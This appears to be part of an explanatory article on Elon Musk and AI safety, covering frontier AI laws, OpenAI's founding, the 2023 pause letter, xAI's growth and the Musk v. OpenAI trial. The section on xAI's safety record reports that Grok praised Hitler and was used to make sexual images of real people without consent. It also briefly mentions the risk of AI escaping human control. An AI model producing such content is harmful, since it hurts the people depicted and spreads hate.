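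### What the law now provides

Several governments now have parts of what Musk asked for in 2023. Twelve companies, including xAI, had already published their own policies for managing severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have such policies. Illinois also requires outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act lets officials examine the models themselves.

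| Law | What it shows about companies' work | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No required outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Independent auditors every year, from 2028 |
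| EU AI Act, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documents and access to models on request | The European Commission, with a panel of independent experts |

California provides information, the first part of insight. Most of this information comes from the companies, although an employee who speaks up can correct them. New York adds officials to interpret what companies report. The Illinois auditors will have to judge whether a company follows its own safety plan, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

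The EU's system is the closest overall to the committee Musk proposed. Its officials can evaluate a model with help from outside experts, which is close to the mix Musk wanted. They can also restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Musk's proposal included neither power. The EU also wrote its rules before its officials had inspected any models under them, the reverse of the order Musk proposed. This gave companies firm duties sooner, but some of the rules may fit the AI of a few years ago better than today's.

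The US government has no comparable power to inspect models routinely. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review unreleased models.

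## OpenAI, the pause letter and his own AI company

Musk told Barker that the AI race needed "a significant third horse" alongside Google DeepMind and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He didn't want to "jump the gun" on announcements, but he said X.AI, Twitter and Tesla might work together much as OpenAI and Microsoft did. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power and could build OpenAI's models into its own products in return.

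Axios reported that Musk thought a serious competitor needed talented people, a lot of expensive computing power and access to data. He already had data from years of public conversation on Twitter and road video recorded by Tesla's cars, but he was well behind on talent and computing power. Asked about China, he said the US had "the most advanced AI", which few people would have disputed two months after the release of GPT-4.

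Prakash also reports Musk's boast that if Tesla built a language model while OpenAI and Microsoft tried to build self-driving cars, Tesla would win. Musk had said almost exactly this to CNBC a week earlier, so she may have confused the two interviews here too.

Musk warned that AI could kill everyone and, in the same conversation, proposed another company to build it. He feared that one company would end up controlling superintelligence, and a new competitor would make that less likely. But it would also add to the pressure on companies not to slow down, which he had warned state governors about in 2017.

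The strong third competitor in the race turned out to be Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. On the day of the summit, Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million.

### Why Musk helped found OpenAI

Musk traces OpenAI's founding to his arguments with Google co-founder Larry Page. He told CNBC that they were once close friends and that he would stay at Page's house and urge him late into the evening to be careful about AI, but Page wasn't worried. Google had bought DeepMind, in which Musk had been an early investor, and he estimated that Google then had three-quarters of the world's AI talent. He said the "final straw" was Page calling him a "specist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species, for siding with humans over machines.

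This is Musk's account, but the physicist Max Tegmark, a friend of his, witnessed a similar argument between Musk and Larry Page and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015. He says he chose the name, which referred to open-source software, and wanted a nonprofit that would share its work, the opposite of Google. He also says he recruited its most important scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who changed his mind several times before joining.

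By 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. They discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority stake and appoint four of the 12 board members, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman would get one seat each, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk later told a jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. The others objected to the control he would have, and the plan collapsed. Early in 2018 he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, but they refused. He left the board that February, citing a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work.

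A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft became its main investor. On CNBC, Musk compared this to funding an organisation to save the Amazon rainforest and watching it become a lumber company. He also worried that Microsoft could cut OpenAI off at any time and might have more control than OpenAI's leaders realised.

The 2017 talks weaken Musk's complaint about profit, because he had been willing to add a for-profit subsidiary that he would control. He answered in court that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a nonprofit into one. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 also weaken his complaint about secrecy. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and Musk replied "Yup".

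Musk has given several figures for his donations to OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had given $100 million, and he told CNBC that it was "on the order of $50 million". In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he put the total at about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. Under oath he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," and the trial record supports that figure for cash. He argued that his reputation and contacts brought the value of his contribution above $100 million (The Next Web, *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*). OpenAI's lawyer compared the cash with a 2015 pledge of up to $1 billion, though the launch announcement had presented that sum as a commitment from a group of donors.

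### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded and leads, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and said governments should impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, the labs were to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. Work on less powerful AI could continue.

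More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when the press first reported it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000. The institute had to remove some early signatures that were fake. Besides signing the letter, Musk had given the institute $10 million for research in 2015 and served as an outside adviser.

Press reports of the summit mention the letter only as background and quote nothing he said about it there. A week earlier, Musk had told CNBC that Tegmark wanted him to sign, that he "knew it would be futile", and that he signed to put his recommendation on record. In June he told VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause.

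Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told Reuters that he didn't see who would stop or whether every country would agree to stop. He said a pause by one group wouldn't solve the problem. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a New York Times podcast that he couldn't see how to make a pause work without governments. Both men had ties to companies that a pause would have restrained, but their objection is a good one. Six months was very little time to negotiate a pause, let alone agree on how companies and countries would check each other's computers. But the signatories had asked governments to step in if companies didn't pause, so Pichai's point was closer to their position than it sounded.

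The pause might also have slowed OpenAI less than the argument suggested. In April Altman said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. None of the leading companies announced a pause in response to the letter.

### Asking rivals to stop

An obvious charge against Musk is that he asked his competitors to pause while he prepared to compete with them. The Nevada filing for X.AI is dated 9 March, so he had the company almost two weeks before the letter appeared. Axios put the registration in April, which is when newspapers noticed it.

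| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk registers X.AI in Nevada |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 17 April | Musk tells Fox News he will build an AI called "TruthGPT" |
| 23 May | At the summit, he calls for a "third horse" |
| 12 July | xAI launches publicly |
| 22 September | A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended |
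| November | xAI releases its first chatbot, Grok |

The pause would have suited a newcomer. OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4, while a company with no model could have hired staff, bought chips and trained anything up to that level. xAI did roughly this, and by its own account the first Grok beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but not GPT-4. Musk could therefore have complied with the pause letter while narrowing OpenAI's lead.

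But a limit on the most powerful models favours companies without such models, whoever proposes it. Thousands of the signatories had no AI company that could benefit. Musk also said he didn't expect the pause to happen, so he can't have been counting on it to hold OpenAI back. That also makes his signature weaker evidence of sincerity, because he gave up nothing by supporting a pause he expected to fail.

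Musk's defenders could also reply that someone can want everyone to pause and still compete while nobody is pausing. Governments do this when they keep their missiles while negotiating a treaty to scrap them. If Musk had stayed out, OpenAI and Google would have carried on, and he would have had less influence over how AI turned out.

But almost every AI company can give the same reply. Altman could, and Anthropic's founders have said something close to it. Each new company makes the race harder to stop, so the argument works best for one that is clearly more careful than those already competing.

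Several kinds of evidence could show which of the two readings is right. Private messages from early 2023 might reveal what Musk hoped the letter would do. If he sincerely supported a pause, he would also accept binding rules on his own company and keep supporting a pause when it went against his interests. His company would spend at least as much on safety as its competitors.

Musk's public record on AI regulation is mixed. He backed California's SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI, but by July 2026 he thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button for AI even if one existed. Simple self-interest doesn't explain the change very well, although he can seem to support a pause only when he has nothing to lose. xAI was behind the leaders by then and might have gained from a halt.

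### xAI's growth and safety record

Musk largely carried out the combination he had described at the summit. xAI trained Grok partly on Twitter posts and offered it to the site's subscribers. In March 2025, xAI merged with the social network, by then called X, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Tesla put Grok in its cars and agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

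xAI did best at computing power, one of the three things Musk had said a competitor needed. Time (2026) reported that it built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. It had more trouble keeping talent, and half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026. By May it was renting computing power to Anthropic, whose staff, Musk wrote, had not set off his "evil detector". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Time that the deal was a sign of too little demand for xAI's own models. Musk may still profit from the deal, but he had called for another competitor, and xAI was now supplying one of the leading AI companies.

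xAI's safety record is poor. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologised. It released Grok 4 the same week without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. A report followed in August. By January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, but Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after.

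A company that is careless about offensive posts and fake nudes could still be careful about the very different risk of an AI escaping human control. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has Musk among its past donors, has graded companies on both. In July 2025 it gave xAI a D overall for safety, below Anthropic's C+ and the C it gave OpenAI, the company Musk had wanted to restrain.

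xAI has also moved in the direction Musk accuses OpenAI of taking. It began as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as to profit. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, only a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. In February 2025, while the case was under way, he led an investor group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but OpenAI refused the offer.

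He also asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's plan to become a more ordinary for-profit company. She declined in March 2025 because he hadn't shown that he was likely to win, but offered an early trial given "the public interest at stake", Fortune (2025) reported. Musk ran a competitor, but twelve former OpenAI employees also filed a brief supporting his view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, leaving the nonprofit with 26% of the new company and Microsoft with 27%.

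The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, with Musk as the first witness. On his first day he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", citing *The Terminator* as an example of the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as an example of the good one (Fortune, 2026). He said the way to prevent the bad outcome was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

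OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried about AI safety mainly when someone else was in charge, though he didn't dispute that AGI might be dangerous. He asked whether anyone besides Musk had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. When Musk said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", Savitt asked whether xAI had that risk too, and Musk answered, "Yes." Musk also seemed to know little about OpenAI's safety work. He replied, "Why would it be a card?" when asked about its "safety card", an informal name for the report a company publishes on a model's risks.

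The judge then told both sides to stop discussing the danger to humanity. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that people didn't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either. The trial would therefore not settle whether Musk was right about AI or whether OpenAI was safer than xAI.

The lawsuit didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission either. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026).

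Whether Musk sued in time depended on when he knew enough to sue. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he testified that he texted Altman in late 2022, calling Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment a "bait and switch", and that Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." If he first had grounds to sue then, he was in time. But in September 2020, more than three years before his first lawsuit, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

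The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities". The appeal will be hard to win, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding in this case. Even if Musk wins, the court might only order another trial.

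The defendants said Musk's real motive was to help xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity rather than to himself. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring, which would have badly hurt xAI's competitor. Like the pause letter, the lawsuit is consistent with either a selfish or an unselfish motive.

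His companies' other cases against OpenAI are more plainly about competition. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced one of its engineers to steal trade secrets, as reported in South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers has appointed a mediator for the antitrust claims remaining from the Oakland case, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

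In a separate lawsuit in Texas, X and SpaceXAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Katz's *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that they resolved their claims against Apple in September. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).
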